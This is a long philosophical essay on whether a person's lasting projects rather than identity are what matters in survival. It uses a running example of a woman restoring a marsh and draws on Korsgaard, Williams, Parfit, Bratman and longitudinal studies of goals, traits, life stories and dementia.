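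Philosophers who write about personal identity often imagine mad surgeons who alter people's memories and characters. Korsgaard thinks these stories disturb us partly because the change comes from outside. "You are not a different person just because you are very different", she writes. A surgeon might turn Joan overnight into someone who wants to build houses on the marsh. Or Joan might come to want this over ten years, as she watches young people leave the village because they can't afford to stay. She ends up with the same desire either way, but only the surgeon breaks the kind of continuity Korsgaard cares about.

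How a person changes matters less than who chose the method. Parfit said that any cause of psychological continuity would be enough for what matters in survival, and Korsgaard can partly agree. A coward who sincerely wants to be brave might take a pill instead of practising, and if he becomes truly brave, his having used a pill is no reason to deny that he is the same person.

Korsgaard admits that some cases are hard, such as a person whom tragedy or trauma changes drastically. The case of K.C., the thrill-seeker who became reserved after a motorcycle accident, looks easier but gives her more trouble. He did nothing to bring about the change, so by her test he lost the continuity that identity requires, yet he is plainly the same man. The test only makes sense if it is about something other than numerical identity. Her own summary points that way, since it concerns the continuity needed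 for what matters to her in her identity. That is much closer to claim (c) than to (b).

### Williams on later selves

Williams, who attacked Kant's moral theory, put projects at the centre of a life. Bagnoli (2025), in *The Predicament of Temporality*, traces his dispute with Kant to different views of the function of reason. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams also replied to an early article by Parfit, which suggested that we might speak of a person's later selves almost as we speak of other people as connectedness fades. *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), a set of class notes on Williams's essay, sets out the reply.

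One difficulty is that much of morality can't use degrees of being the same person. Suppose Joan promises a friend that she will be with him when he dies, and he has changed greatly by then. She can't keep the promise in proportion to how much he is still the man she made it to. Williams concluded that building Parfit's theory into our moral thought would take too radical a revision, not that the theory was inconsistent.

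Degrees fit better with people's concern for their own future, which tends to fade with distance. But Williams thought that talk of later selves misleads us even here. Joan thinks of the woman she will be at 70 as herself from the start, and the only question is how much she will have changed. When she takes an interest in a stranger, by contrast, she first picks the stranger out and then learns whether they have anything in common.

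The same applies when projects conflict. If Joan at 30 suspects that at 60 she will want to sell to a developer, she might wonder whether to prevent the sale in advance. Williams thought that such reasoning assumes that both projects belong to one person. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) credits him with a further point, that even if a person's stages differ in ways that matter, it doesn't follow that the differences between separate people matter less.

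So Williams does not support claim (b). He thought that projects give Joan a reason to go on, and that they can do this because they are already hers. Thomas says in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* that ground projects constitute a person's "practical identity", but this is close to what Williams called character, and a person can lose one practical identity and acquire another.

### Caring, planning and sharing a project

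The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt came closer to (b) in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). He observed that a creature could have one desire after another in a life made up of separate moments, and suggested that some animals live like this. But caring has to last for a while, because someone who cared about a thing for only a moment would be indistinguishable from someone acting on impulse. A woman who cares about a marsh stands to gain or lose over many years, depending on how the marsh does, and by guiding her actions accordingly she binds the moments of her life together. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* likens Frankfurt's wholehearted commitments to Williams's ground projects, since both lie deep enough to govern a person's whole existence.

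Frankfurt's contrast between caring about things and living from one moment to the next is helpful. But a dog that lives from one moment to the next is still one dog all its life, so whatever else caring adds, a dog doesn't need it to persist over time.

Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, describes more exactly how the binding works. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) he treated plans as partial decisions that people fill in later. Once Joan decides in January to breach the wall in September, she stops asking whether to do it and starts asking how. The decision also rules out other options, such as renting the field to a farmer for the winter. Bratman later added policies, which are general decisions about recurring situations. Joan might have a policy of never using weedkiller. She might also have a policy about what to count as a reason, such as giving no weight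 to her wish to please the neighbours when deciding about the marsh.

Bratman thinks that plans and policies can represent where a person stands because they help to create and maintain the psychological links that Locke and Parfit described. Joan remembers deciding on her project, expects to follow through, and adjusts this year's work to last year's. On this view, a long project matters more than the memory of a breakfast because it keeps producing new links. Plans are therefore one of the ways continuity comes about, rather than an alternative to it.

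Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) argues that projects can make someone one person over time. In her account, a person exists wherever a set of thoughts and intentions comes with a commitment to overall rational unity, which means removing contradictions, ranking aims and acting on what is judged best all things considered. The commitment has a point because some project requires this unity. The account doesn't refer to a body, and Rovane accepts that several human beings could make up one person and that one human being could contain several.

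### Does the project presuppose the person?

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected that Locke's memory theory is circular because memory already depends on identity. A theory based on projects seems to have the same problem. If Joan at 70 is carrying on her own project, and not taking over somebody else's, she must already be the person who began it.

Parfit's quasi-intentions avoid the circularity because one person can form them and another can carry them out. But a young neighbour who inherits Joan's notebooks may also carry out Joan's intentions, so the project alone doesn't explain why Joan at 70 is Joan and the neighbour is not. The explanation could be the body or the brain, or the thousands of small psychological links that the neighbour lacks.

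Korsgaard writes that in pursuing careers and friendships people "both presuppose and construct" a continuing identity. Presupposing that identity means it already exists, while constructing it raises the question of who does the constructing. She has a decent answer for a single moment. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been separated behave normally in everyday life because the two halves find other ways to communicate. When one half turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the tug and looks too. So parts that are not themselves a person can work together as one agent without anything already being in charge.

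This answer is harder to extend over time, because something has to determine which parts are working together. Joan's plan draws on Joan's memories and not her sister's because they occur in the same living body, and Korsgaard acknowledges that shared embodiment is part of the explanation. The view that people make themselves by telling the story of their lives faces a similar objection. Hummel (2018), in a thesis also called *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, mentions the worry that memories and hopes need some unity before anyone can arrange them into a story.

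The circle does no harm if the question is about character. *What makes me the person I am* gives the examples of a devout Catholic who decides to visit Rome because of his faith, and someone set on making money who decides to become a stockbroker and then comes to regard the job as part of who he is. Purposes and defining traits shape each other, and neither has to come first. In the same way, Joan shapes the marsh and is shaped by it. But a person has to exist throughout this process for it to happen.

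Gaps between projects are an equal problem for (b). Suppose Joan sells the land at 45, spends a miserable year with no aims beyond getting through the week, and then takes up beekeeping. No single project or chain of overlapping projects connects her work on the marsh to her beekeeping, but nobody would say that one woman ended that year and another began. A plan can also be longer than a life. Joan's covers 150 years, but having it doesn't make her last until the marsh is finished.

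### Several agents in one body, and one agent in several

Hummel raises a sharper problem for Korsgaard. Joan in her early twenties might care only about having a good time for the next few years. She would have to cooperate with herself next Tuesday, or she would never get to a party. But she would have no need to cooperate with herself at 50, who will be left with the debts and the damaged liver. Korsgaard's argument shows that an agent must cooperate with her future self for some time ahead, but not that she must care about her life as a whole. How far ahead she must cooperate depends on what she wants.

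Hummel adds that someone might be more tightly bound to the people around her than to her own later years. At 70 Joan meets her helpers every week, argues with them about the creeks and abides by the vote. As agents, she and her helpers are more unified than she and the girl who ran up the debts. Korsgaard accepts that agents come in different sizes, and that a group that wants to act as one forms itself into a sort of person. But she still treats the human body as special, because its parts are under the greatest pressure to act together. Rovane doesn't give the body this special status, so for her the marsh committee might literally be a person if it were committed to thinking and acting as one.

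This is less absurd than it sounds, since a committee can make promises, change its mind and owe money, but it can't have toothache. Korsgaard concedes in a note that physical pains have less to do with which person someone is than almost any other mental event, and she takes our dread of them to show how strongly we identify with the animals that we also are. This is a large concession, because the case of the two selfish patients, one of whom has to pay to spare the other's body a terrible pain, is about who will feel the pain. If the animal or the brain determines who will feel it, then being a person in Rovane's sense, or an agent in Korsgaard's, isn't what people have in mind when they ask whether they will be there tomorrow.

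### People with no life plan

Royce's definition works badly for people who don't plan. A man might run a café, be fond of his sister and his football team, and never have thought about where he will be in ten years. Strawson's Episodic people, who don't feel that they were there in the past, might live like this, though they don't have to. Royce would have to say that the café owner is less of a self than Joan, which is unkind and doesn't seem true.

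Planning may also be the wrong model for good lives in general. Steinfath (2023), in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, criticises a picture he builds from Bratman and Rawls, in which people can rationally plan the future and shape it to suit their ends. Williams similarly objected that Rawls's approach treats a life as a rectangle that its owner has to fill in as well as possible. People cannot step outside their lives to judge them in this way. Joan at 30 judges what would be a good way to spend her sixties by what she cares about at 30, and even if she thinks her present values are poor, she thinks so because of her present dissatisfaction. Williams also allowed that everyday concerns can keep a person going, and thought it a good sign if the question of what one's life is for never comes up.

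Someone who defends (b) can lower the requirement for what counts as a project. Frankfurt's account covers the café owner because he cares about his sister, and Korsgaard's covers him because he orders milk for Thursday. But the less a project has to be, the less of a life it can hold together, and the milk order connects him only as far as Thursday.

### Do the Kantian replies to Parfit fail?

Assuming that Parfit's theory of identity is correct, Anomaly argues that Korsgaard's main argument fails. He reconstructs her argument as follows. To have long relationships and projects, people must have, or construct, an identity that spans a significant stretch of time. They do have such relationships and projects, so they must have such an identity. But a friendship can last a few months and a rewarding project a few weeks, so the premises are true only if a "significant" stretch can be short.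 In that case, the conclusion doesn't establish an identity that lasts a whole life.

He finds a similar gap in the argument that a present self needs the cooperation of later ones. Parfit never held that ordinary people are a string of separate selves, and he thought talk of successive selves suits only cases with a sharp break. On Parfit's view as well as Korsgaard's, the Joan who carries out a plan can be the same self who made it. So the argument works only against an extreme version of reductionism.

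Korsgaard also relies on Kant's distinction between two standpoints. People can look at themselves from outside, as natural objects whose behaviour has causes, or from inside, as agents who have to choose. Korsgaard regards the standpoints as equally legitimate. Anomaly objects that if Pablo Picasso at 25 and at 75 is not the same person from the outside view but is the same person from the inside view, both views can't be right. Korsgaard could say that truth is relative to a standpoint, but then nobody could ever describe people as they really are. Or she could say that it is useful to believe in a lasting self, as it may be useful for a mother to keep believing that her son is innocent despite the evidence against him. But that would only give people a reason to ignore Parfit when they make decisions, without showing that he is mistaken.

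The English philosopher Simon Blackburn made a related reply. He thought that people deciding what to do can't help seeing their future identity as definite, whatever they believe in theory. Anomaly answers that someone just diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease may well think of the man he will become as only partly himself, and plan accordingly. Even if nobody could escape the belief, it could still be false.

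Anomaly argues that practical reasoning depends on facts. A passenger can't decide which train to take to Brooklyn without believing something about where the trains go, and facts about identity may matter in the same way. He cites Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist whose beliefs about his later self guide what he does now. The young man expects to inherit land and means to give it to the peasants, but he fears that age will make him greedy. So he signs a contract to give the land away and makes his wife promise not to release him from it, telling her that if he loses his ideals she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

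The objection about whole lives seems right, and it agrees with Hummel's. The contradiction about Picasso is less certain, because it depends on "identical" meaning the same thing from both standpoints. Korsgaard may mean only that Picasso at 75 is the same agent as Picasso at 25. Hummel finds her text unclear on this and reports that other commentators read it differently from one another. If she means only that, the contradiction disappears, but so does most of her disagreement with Parfit about numerical identity, because she would be telling him which of his links matter most. Hummel thinks a rich enough version of psychological continuity, with plans and endorsements as well as memories, could accommodate nearly everything Korsgaard says.

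The train example also doesn't settle who is right about reasons. A passenger can learn from a map how to get to Brooklyn, but not whether to go. Parfit thought that someone who accepts reductionism can defensibly either care specially about their own future or not. His view leaves the choice open, which is roughly what Korsgaard said about metaphysics.

### Life trajectories

Savage (2023), in *What Matters in Survival*, abandons identity and asks what a later person must have for an earlier one to get what matters. Savage's answer is a self-directed life trajectory, a path through the world that begins with something the person decides to do and that later decisions continue to shape.

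The argument begins with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user endless pleasant but illusory experiences. Someone inside it keeps all their memories, desires and traits, so Parfit's relation R is intact. Savage expects most people to recoil from it anyway. Savage's explanation is that the user can no longer form true beliefs about the world or act on it, and so has lost the self-direction that makes someone a person.

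Savage then describes a patient with a fatal brain disease who has two options. Doctors can store the patient's whole psychology on a device that must stay extremely cold, so the patient could communicate only through a screen. Or they can compress it to fit inside a cloned body, losing some memories and desires, as a compressed photograph of a tiger loses detail but still shows a tiger. The compressed patient could still carry out every plan they thought important. Savage suspects that most people would choose the clone, even though it preserves fewer psychological links.

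A trajectory also depends on permanent facts about what a person once did, such as being the one who breached the sea wall. A successor must be able to take on these facts. She has to believe that she breached the wall and be willing to take the credit, and other people have to be able to give it to her. Dividing into two therefore doesn't preserve what matters, because two women can't both be the only person who breached the wall. This lets Savage reject Parfit's view that dividing is about as good as surviving, without claiming that identity matters.

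These judgements come from Savage's own sense of what people would say, not from a survey, and they have other explanations. Someone might prefer the clone because they want to walk about and eat dinner. Suppose Joan spent ten years in the experience machine and came out furious at having lost a decade. She would be furious because the decade was hers, so the machine looks like a terrible way to spend part of a life rather than a way of ceasing to exist. If somebody told her beforehand that she would be in pain in there, she would dread it. Savage worries about losing the line between a life worth living and what matters in survival, since a man might prize his lucky big toe so highly that he thought losing it would kill him. The proposed safeguard, that what matters must have to do with being a person, rules out the toe but doesn't answer Joan's case.

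The argument from sole credit isn't strong either. If Joan divides, each of the two women can say that she remembers breaching the wall and deserves half the credit. Losing the other half is a real loss, but it is nothing like dying. People suffer the same sort of loss when a colleague's name goes on their work.

### What is left of the three claims

Projects can't be what makes someone numerically the same person over time, because people last through gaps in their projects and the same project can pass through several people. But long projects do help make a life the work of one agent, to a greater degree in some lives than in others.

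These arguments don't affect claim (a), that goals change less than the sense of self does, because none of them depends on how long goals actually last.

Claim (c) is the best answer to why Joan should want to be around in 40 years. Korsgaard's authorial connections explain why Joan might care more about keeping her plans than her memories, and the patient who chooses the clone would presumably share that preference. But neither the connections nor the patient's choice shows that Joan has to carry out the plans herself. Korsgaard and Savage both link what matters with a person's own agency, but the marsh committee also has agency, and it will still be meeting after Joan dies.

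## Do people's goals in fact change less than their sense of who they are?

Joan at 70 is still working on the marsh, but she feels little connection with the young woman who breached the sea wall. If most lives were like hers, claim (a) would be true, and people's goals would change less than their sense of self. But we can just as easily imagine a man who gives up three careers and feels like himself throughout. To find out which is more common, psychologists have to question the same people many years apart.

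### What a stability figure can and can't show

The usual measure is rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose four students rate how important it is to them to help others, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), and rate it again at 40. Here are two ways it might turn out:

| | At 18 | At 40, outcome A | At 40, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
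| Ann | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with the ratings at 18 | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In outcome A, all four care less than they did, and Dev has given up the goal altogether. The correlation is still 1.0 because their order hasn't changed. In outcome B, the group cares as much as before on average, but Ann has swapped places with Ben and Cara with Dev, so the correlation falls to 0.6. A correlation can therefore stay high while everyone's goals fade. Psychologists report the change in the average separately, usually in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average.

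If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 between two dates means that someone in the top half of a group at the first date has about a 70% chance of being in the top half at the second. With a correlation of 0, the chance is 50%.

### Berkeley students at 18 and 41

The best long-term study of goals began with 508 students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2020) traced 251 of them at about age 41. The students rated the importance of around two dozen life goals seven times, including six times during college, and completed a 60-item personality questionnaire three times. The table compares their answers at the end of college and at midlife.

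| | Rank-order stability | Change in average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | | |
| Family and relationships | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| Religious | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Aesthetic (such as writing good fiction) | 0.62 | −0.20 |
| Political | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Economic | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| Social (such as helping others in need) | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Hedonistic (such as having fun) | 0.44 | −0.09 |
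| *Average of the seven, ignoring signs* | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| **Personality traits** | | |
| Openness to experience | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | +0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.57 | +0.56 |
| Neuroticism | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| *Average of the five, ignoring signs* | 0.62 | 0.23 |

People fill in the personality questionnaire about themselves, marking how true each statement is of them. Their answers are therefore part of their picture of who they are, which is half of what "sense of self" means. This comparison counts against claim (a), because goals and self-described traits are about equally stable in rank, with traits slightly ahead. A student in the top half on a typical goal at 22 had about a 69% chance of still being in the top half at 41, compared with 71% for a typical trait.

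The column of averages seems to fit claim (a) better. These people came to describe themselves as much more conscientious and less anxious, while the importance of their goals changed only a little. So whether goals change less than self-image depends partly on which kind of change we count.

Nearly all the change in goals was downward. When Atherton and colleagues fitted a trend to each person's ratings from 18 to 40, religious goals declined in 63% of people, social goals in 77%, and every other kind in at least 90%. The figure for hedonistic goals was 100% because the model estimated almost no difference between people in how fast these goals declined, so it gave everyone much the same small decline.

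People whose ratings fell furthest on one goal tended to fall on others too, so they weren't simply replacing old goals with new ones. Atherton and colleagues think that people prune their goals as they age, because some are achieved, some are out of reach and some conflict. A mother of three might well rate "having children" lower than she did at 18. They also distinguish how important a goal is to someone from how hard she works at it. A student can rate seven goals as very important and do little about any of them, and at 40 she may rate only two of them highly and work hard at both. So Joan could become more committed to the marsh while her ratings fell.

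All the students had attended a selective university, and half of them dropped out of the study, so other people's goals may be more or less stable. A bigger problem for claim (a) is that the questionnaire asks about kinds of goals rather than particular projects. "Taking part in volunteer community and public service" would cover Joan's marsh, but if she left it at 45 to work in a hospice, her answer need not change. Figures like these therefore probably overstate how long particular projects last.

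### Younger people and smaller goals

A newer study followed two representative samples of young Icelanders (485 and 1,339 people) for 12 years from late adolescence. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements*, most goals again became less important, but family and community goals did not. Rank-order stability was fairly high, meaning that people who valued a goal more than their peers did tended to keep doing so.

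So was profile stability, which is closer to what claim (a) is about. It compares a person's goals with one another, not with other people's. If Joan puts nature first, friends second and money last at both 18 and 30, her profile is stable, however other people's goals change. The measure makes people look a little more stable than they are, since nearly everyone ranks friends above fame at any age. The researchers also found that single goals within the same broad category sometimes changed in different ways, which is another reason not to treat a stable category as a stable project.

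Over shorter periods, goals sometimes look less stable than traits. Atherton and colleagues cite a study in which life goals correlated at 0.40 to 0.64 over two years, while traits correlated at 0.65 to 0.75. Middle-aged twins showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

Psychologists use the term "personal projects" for goals narrower than life goals, such as getting a good mark in an exam or applying for an internship. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Personal Persistence and Personal Projects* (Brandstätter, 2004), 389 students each rated about eight of their projects, on matters from coursework to health and leisure. Many such projects are bound to end within months, because the exam takes place or the internship goes to someone else. So claim (a) is weaker for narrower goals. Joan's marsh is an exception, since it is as specific as an exam but lasts as long as a career.

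### The stories people tell about their lives

A person's sense of self includes their history as well as their traits. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to tell their life stories and then asking again years later. *How stable is the personal past* (Köber and Habermas, 2017) reports a study of this kind in Germany with 164 people in six age groups. Participants chose their seven most important memories, then spent about 15 minutes telling the story of their whole life. The researchers counted how many of the memories and how many parts of the life story people repeated.

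| Age at the later telling | Parts of the life story retold after 4 years | Important memories chosen again after 4 years | Parts of the life story retold after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| 20 | 34% | 25% | 20% |
| 24 | 41% | 29% | 24% |
| 28 | 58% | 34% | 39% |
| 44 | 60% | 36% | not measured |
| 69 | 63% | 45% | not measured |

One boy, called Benjamin in the study, chose taking up karate as one of his most important memories in 2003 and 2007, but not in 2011, when the only memory left from his original seven was entering high school. A man called Thomas, aged 44 at the later telling, kept three of his seven, including his first long-term relationship and the birth of his first child. Events that most people in a culture expect to go through, such as starting school or having children, lasted better than others.

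Adults drop about 40% of their life story within four years, but this supports claim (a) less than it seems to, because people tend to tell their stories differently each time. The 20-year-olds repeated only 60% of theirs after two weeks, when little about them can have changed. The same group, in their late twenties, repeated 58% after four years. In an older study that Köber and Habermas cite, students asked for ten key events from their lives repeated 22.5% of them after three months and 17.2% after three years. Most of the apparent change had already happened by the third month, so it probably has more to do with the telling than with the self.

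In *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time*, Camia reports that people could still remember events they had left out of their life stories when prompted, and that they included events that mattered to them personally at the time of telling. Camia takes this to support the view that current goals and concerns influence which events people select. Joan might tell her life at 30 as the story of a birdwatcher, and at 70 as the story of someone who saw the floods coming. If so, part of the change in her life story comes from a change in her project, and that part can't be evidence that the project is the steadier of the two.

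The themes of people's life stories may last longer than the events in them. Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, continued the German study to 12 years. They counted how often each story included themes of agency, such as achievement and self-mastery, and of communion, such as love and friendship. In the four younger groups, scores four years apart correlated at 0.27 for agency and 0.35 for communion. These correlations are low, but even over two weeks they were only 0.46 and 0.66. Dividing the four-year figures by the two-week figures gives about 0.6 for agency and 0.5 for communion, a rough estimate of how stable the themes would look if the measure were perfect.

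Over a similar four years, from the start to the end of college, the Berkeley students' goals correlated at 0.63 on average and their traits at 0.68, after a more careful correction for measurement error. The Germans were younger, some only eight at the start, and younger people change faster. After 12 years, the communion theme still correlated at 0.34, but the correlation for agency had fallen to about zero. This might mean that the stories people tell about their achievements are less steady than their goals, but the finding comes from 87 people who were at most 20 when the study began.

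### What is left when memory goes

People with severe amnesia are a more extreme test, because they have lost the memories that make up their life stories. D.B. still knew his own traits after losing every memory of his past, but a person can know their traits without having any plans. There is much less evidence about whether people with amnesia keep their values and long-term aims.

Studies of Alzheimer's disease conflict on whether patients keep their sense of self. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) reviews some studies in which losing memories of one's own life weakened patients' sense of self, and others in which the sense of self lasted as long as the patient's personality did. Patients' reports are also hard to interpret, because many patients don't know that they are ill, and someone who can't remember what she was like ten years ago can't easily judge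 whether she has changed.

Strohminger and Nichols got round this by asking people close to the patients. After an iron rod went through the front of Phineas Gage's brain and his character changed, his friends said that he was "no longer Gage". Strohminger and Nichols wanted to know which kinds of change make people say this. They had already found that people associate moral traits with someone's identity more than other mental or physical traits, but much of the research in this area relied on imaginary cases. For the 2015 study they recruited 248 people through online support groups for families and friends. Three-quarters of them were the patient's husband, wife or partner.

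The patients had one of three diseases. Alzheimer's is known mainly for memory loss. Frontotemporal dementia often damages the front of the brain and makes people dishonest, tactless or cold. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mostly destroys control of the muscles, so it served as a comparison. Relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and 15 other traits, such as curiosity, humour and creativity. They also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger and whether they were "still the same person underneath".

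On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), the average answer to that last question was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Relatives rated the three diseases as about equally disabling in daily life, so general severity doesn't explain the difference.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted the identity answers when the others were held constant. On a scale where 0 means no relation, moral change scored 0.73 and difficulty with language scored 0.15. Loss of memory, changes in non-moral traits and depression all scored close to 0. Strohminger's summary, in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, is that people can change a good deal without seeming to have become someone else.

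The result about memory is less certain than it seems. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, the figure for memory loss was 0.28, against 0.52 for moral change. With so few people, 0.28 could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real effect. The survey was also done only once, so relatives had to judge from memory how much a patient had changed. Someone hurt by a husband's coldness may both rate his compassion lower and say that he seems like a stranger. The findings are also about how people judge others. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that competence may matter more, and morality less, when people judge their own identity.

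The study didn't ask about goals, but some details bear on them. Decreased motivation, a common symptom of frontotemporal dementia, made no difference to whether patients seemed like themselves. Apathy was among the changes that mattered, because the analysis grouped it with antisocial behaviour, loss of empathy and loss of inhibition. The moral traits included loyalty and duty, which are close to what Williams would call commitments to people. Joan's husband would probably still recognise her if she stopped digging creeks, but he might not if she stopped caring what happened to him. So the projects that make someone seem like the same person to others may be mainly the ones that involve other people. In the Berkeley study, family and relationship goals also had the highest rank-order stability.

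### Has anyone used a common scale?

Ideally, researchers would ask the same people every few years what they are trying to do, what they are like, and how much they feel like the same person they were before, using equally reliable measures for all three. No study covering decades seems to have done this. Atherton and colleagues come closest, having measured goals and traits in the same people over the same years, but they didn't ask about life stories or whether people felt they were still the same person.

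Brandstätter measured projects and self-continuity in the same students, but only once. Some explained how a person stays the same by playing down the change, and others by telling a story that linked the stages of a life. Overall, the two groups rated their projects similarly, though they differed on particular kinds of project. This gives a little support to Strawson's view that people with very different senses of self can be equally committed to what they do, although these students differed in how they explained continuity, not in whether they felt it.

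Correlations from separate studies are hard to compare, even though they all run from −1 to 1, because they depend heavily on the question asked. *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis* measured how firmly young adults had made commitments and how far they identified with them, and the scores had stability figures of 0.49 and 0.42 over a single year. The Berkeley goals were more stable than that over 18 years. This doesn't show that identity is more fragile than goals, because the scores measure how settled people feel about their choices, and someone can be unsettled about a career for years without changing it.

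### A feeling that may hardly change

The feeling of being the same person may instead barely change in a lifetime, while its contents change, such as the traits people claim, the events they mention and the goals they pursue. In *Sameness and the self*, Klein sharply distinguishes the feeling of being the same self from the evidence people offer for it. Someone may have the feeling without being able to give any evidence for it.

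*Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, a systematic review of research on what makes people feel continuous, lists several sources of that feeling besides memory, including signals from inside the body, the experience of having a body, nostalgia and a stable course of life. Its conclusion suggests that having several sources protects the feeling when one of them fails. A stable course of life is the source closest to projects. Joan's 40 years on the marsh may help her feel like the same woman, but so may signals from inside her body, such as her heartbeat.

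People can also keep their sense of continuity by explaining what has changed. The title of a 2015 paper by Habermas and Köber indicates that reasoning about one's life softens the effect of disruptions on that sense. If Joan can explain why her divorce made her more patient, her patience becomes part of her life story rather than a break in it.

Studies of reported continuity seem to contradict this reading. *A Review of Temporal Self-Perceptions Among Emerging Adults* concludes that people report only weak to moderate continuity between their past, present and future selves. But most of these studies measure how similar people think these selves are, rather than whether they think they are the same person. Joan would give her 30-year-old self a low score for similarity and still be certain that she was that woman. Only her answer about similarity can vary.

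Surveys that ask people on one date about many dates don't settle the question either. *Longitudinal Trajectories of Health as Precursors of Average Levels and Temporal Patterns* (Lu, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,655 German adults on how continuous they felt with themselves one, five and ten years in the past and future. These answers describe how distant other years seem today. They can't show whether someone who feels continuous now will still feel so in ten years, and people are poor at predicting how much they will change.

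If the feeling of being the same person really is almost constant across people and ages, rank-order stability is the wrong way to measure it. Suppose everyone in the Berkeley study had answered "certainly" at every age when asked whether they were the person who had enrolled in 1992. Nobody's answer would have changed, but everyone would be tied, so no correlation could be calculated.

On this reading, claim (a) is false of the feeling of being the same person, because goals cannot change less than a feeling that never changes. The claim may still be true of some of the contents of people's sense of self. Family and religious goals kept their ranks better than neuroticism or conscientiousness did, and the average importance of goals shifted less than people's descriptions of themselves. But a feeling this steady would not show whether a person's projects had lasted. Joan would be just as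 sure of being herself if she had sold the marsh at 45, and even the Tibetan monastics who denied having a lasting self seemed unable to stop feeling that they had one.

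## Is the continuity of a project an illusion?

Joan never sold the marsh, and she would say she has spent 40 years on one project, but she may be wrong. Parfit thought that most people believe they have a deeper unity than they do, and they might make the same mistake about their projects. Perhaps a project seems to last only because people describe it vaguely or forget what they used to want.

### How closely to look

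Suppose that someone had visited Joan at three ages and noted what she was doing:

| | At 30 | At 50 | At 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Digs creeks with a hired digger, following her own plan | Lets the tide cut the creeks and fences out cattle | Persuades helpers and neighbours to let the marsh spread inland |
| Reason | She loves wading birds | A carbon grant pays for the upkeep | Floods threaten the village |
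| Standard of success | Redshanks nest there | The soil stores as much carbon as she promised the funder | The marsh weakens storm waves before they reach the houses |

The visitor can accurately say that Joan has had one project for 40 years, "restoring the marsh", or that she has had three in a row on the same site, judging by their methods, reasons and standards of success.

People tend to describe selves more strictly than projects. Joan's friends called her a different person after her divorce because her temper and tastes had changed. But "a stubborn woman who likes being outdoors" fits her at 30, 50 and 70, and probably at eight. So when someone says that Joan's project has outlasted her self, they may only be describing the project loosely and the self strictly. In the Berkeley study, which used fairly loose descriptions for both, goals and traits were about equally stable.

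A description that never affects what a person does is too loose to be a description of her project. "Doing some good in the world" could cover a whole life, but it rules out almost nothing. Joan's aim of "restoring the marsh" kept her from renting the field to a farmer and guided what she did on the morning after a storm.

A description of a project can also be too strict. To test this, we can ask how Joan at 30 would feel if things turned out differently. If the tide cut better creeks than her digger could, she would presumably be delighted. Digging was then only a means, and she could give it up without changing the project. But if she would have called it a failure for the plants and silt to come back without the redshanks, the birds were part of her aim, and the Joan who talks only about floods has a somewhat different project. Joan at 30 may never have thought about this, though, in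 which case there may be no answer.

### If selves are chains, so are projects

On Parfit's view, a person's continued existence consists only in links between physical and mental states. The same must then be true of a project that Joan carries in her head. She forms an intention at 30, amends it at 50 and acts on the amended version at 70, and no fact beyond such links makes this a single intention.

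Parfit's argument from a long series of tiny operations also applies to projects. Suppose Joan changes one small thing every year. She allows a footpath, then a hide for birdwatchers, then a car park, a café and a few holiday cabins, and after 40 years the place is a holiday village. Each year's plan was almost the same as the one before. The restoration has plainly ended, but nobody could say in which year. Anyone who gave up the idea of a lasting self because of this kind of argument has the same reason to doubt that projects last.

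This doesn't make projects unreal, any more than it makes persons unreal. Parfit thought that nations and clubs exist, although some questions about whether they have survived have no answer. But the symmetry between selves and projects means we can't prefer projects on the grounds that they have the deep unity selves lack. Claim (c), that the continuation of a person's projects is what matters in survival, requires only worthwhile links between earlier and later aims.

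An unanswerable question about whether a project is still the same one is also easier to live with than the same question about a person. Joan would be alarmed if nobody could say whether the woman in pain tomorrow will be her. But she can decide whether she likes a restored marsh with a café in it, even if nobody can say whether it is still the same restoration.

### Remembering what one wanted

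A more worrying possibility is that people unconsciously falsify their own past, which Strawson calls revision. At 70, Joan might say that her project was always about the floods, and believe it, because revising feels like remembering. Pride and shame often cause revision, and people can revise to their own disadvantage as well as in their favour. But a forgetful person who likes coherence may also revise without such a motive. If Joan has revised her past, she may have had her supposedly 40-year-old aim for only five years.

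Strawson gives the example of John Dean, a lawyer in Richard Nixon's White House who testified about his conversations with Nixon during the Watergate scandal. Tapes later showed that Dean had been right about where each man basically stood but wrong about what they had said. People may likewise remember the general direction of a long project more reliably than its details. Strawson is more pessimistic about people who like telling stories about themselves. He cites research suggesting that each conscious recall of an event alters the memory, and concludes that the more people retell their lives, the further they are likely to drift from the truth.

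He doesn't think everyone revises, and he counts himself among those who don't revise much. He admits that this is the easiest of his claims about himself to doubt, because someone who revised wouldn't notice doing it.

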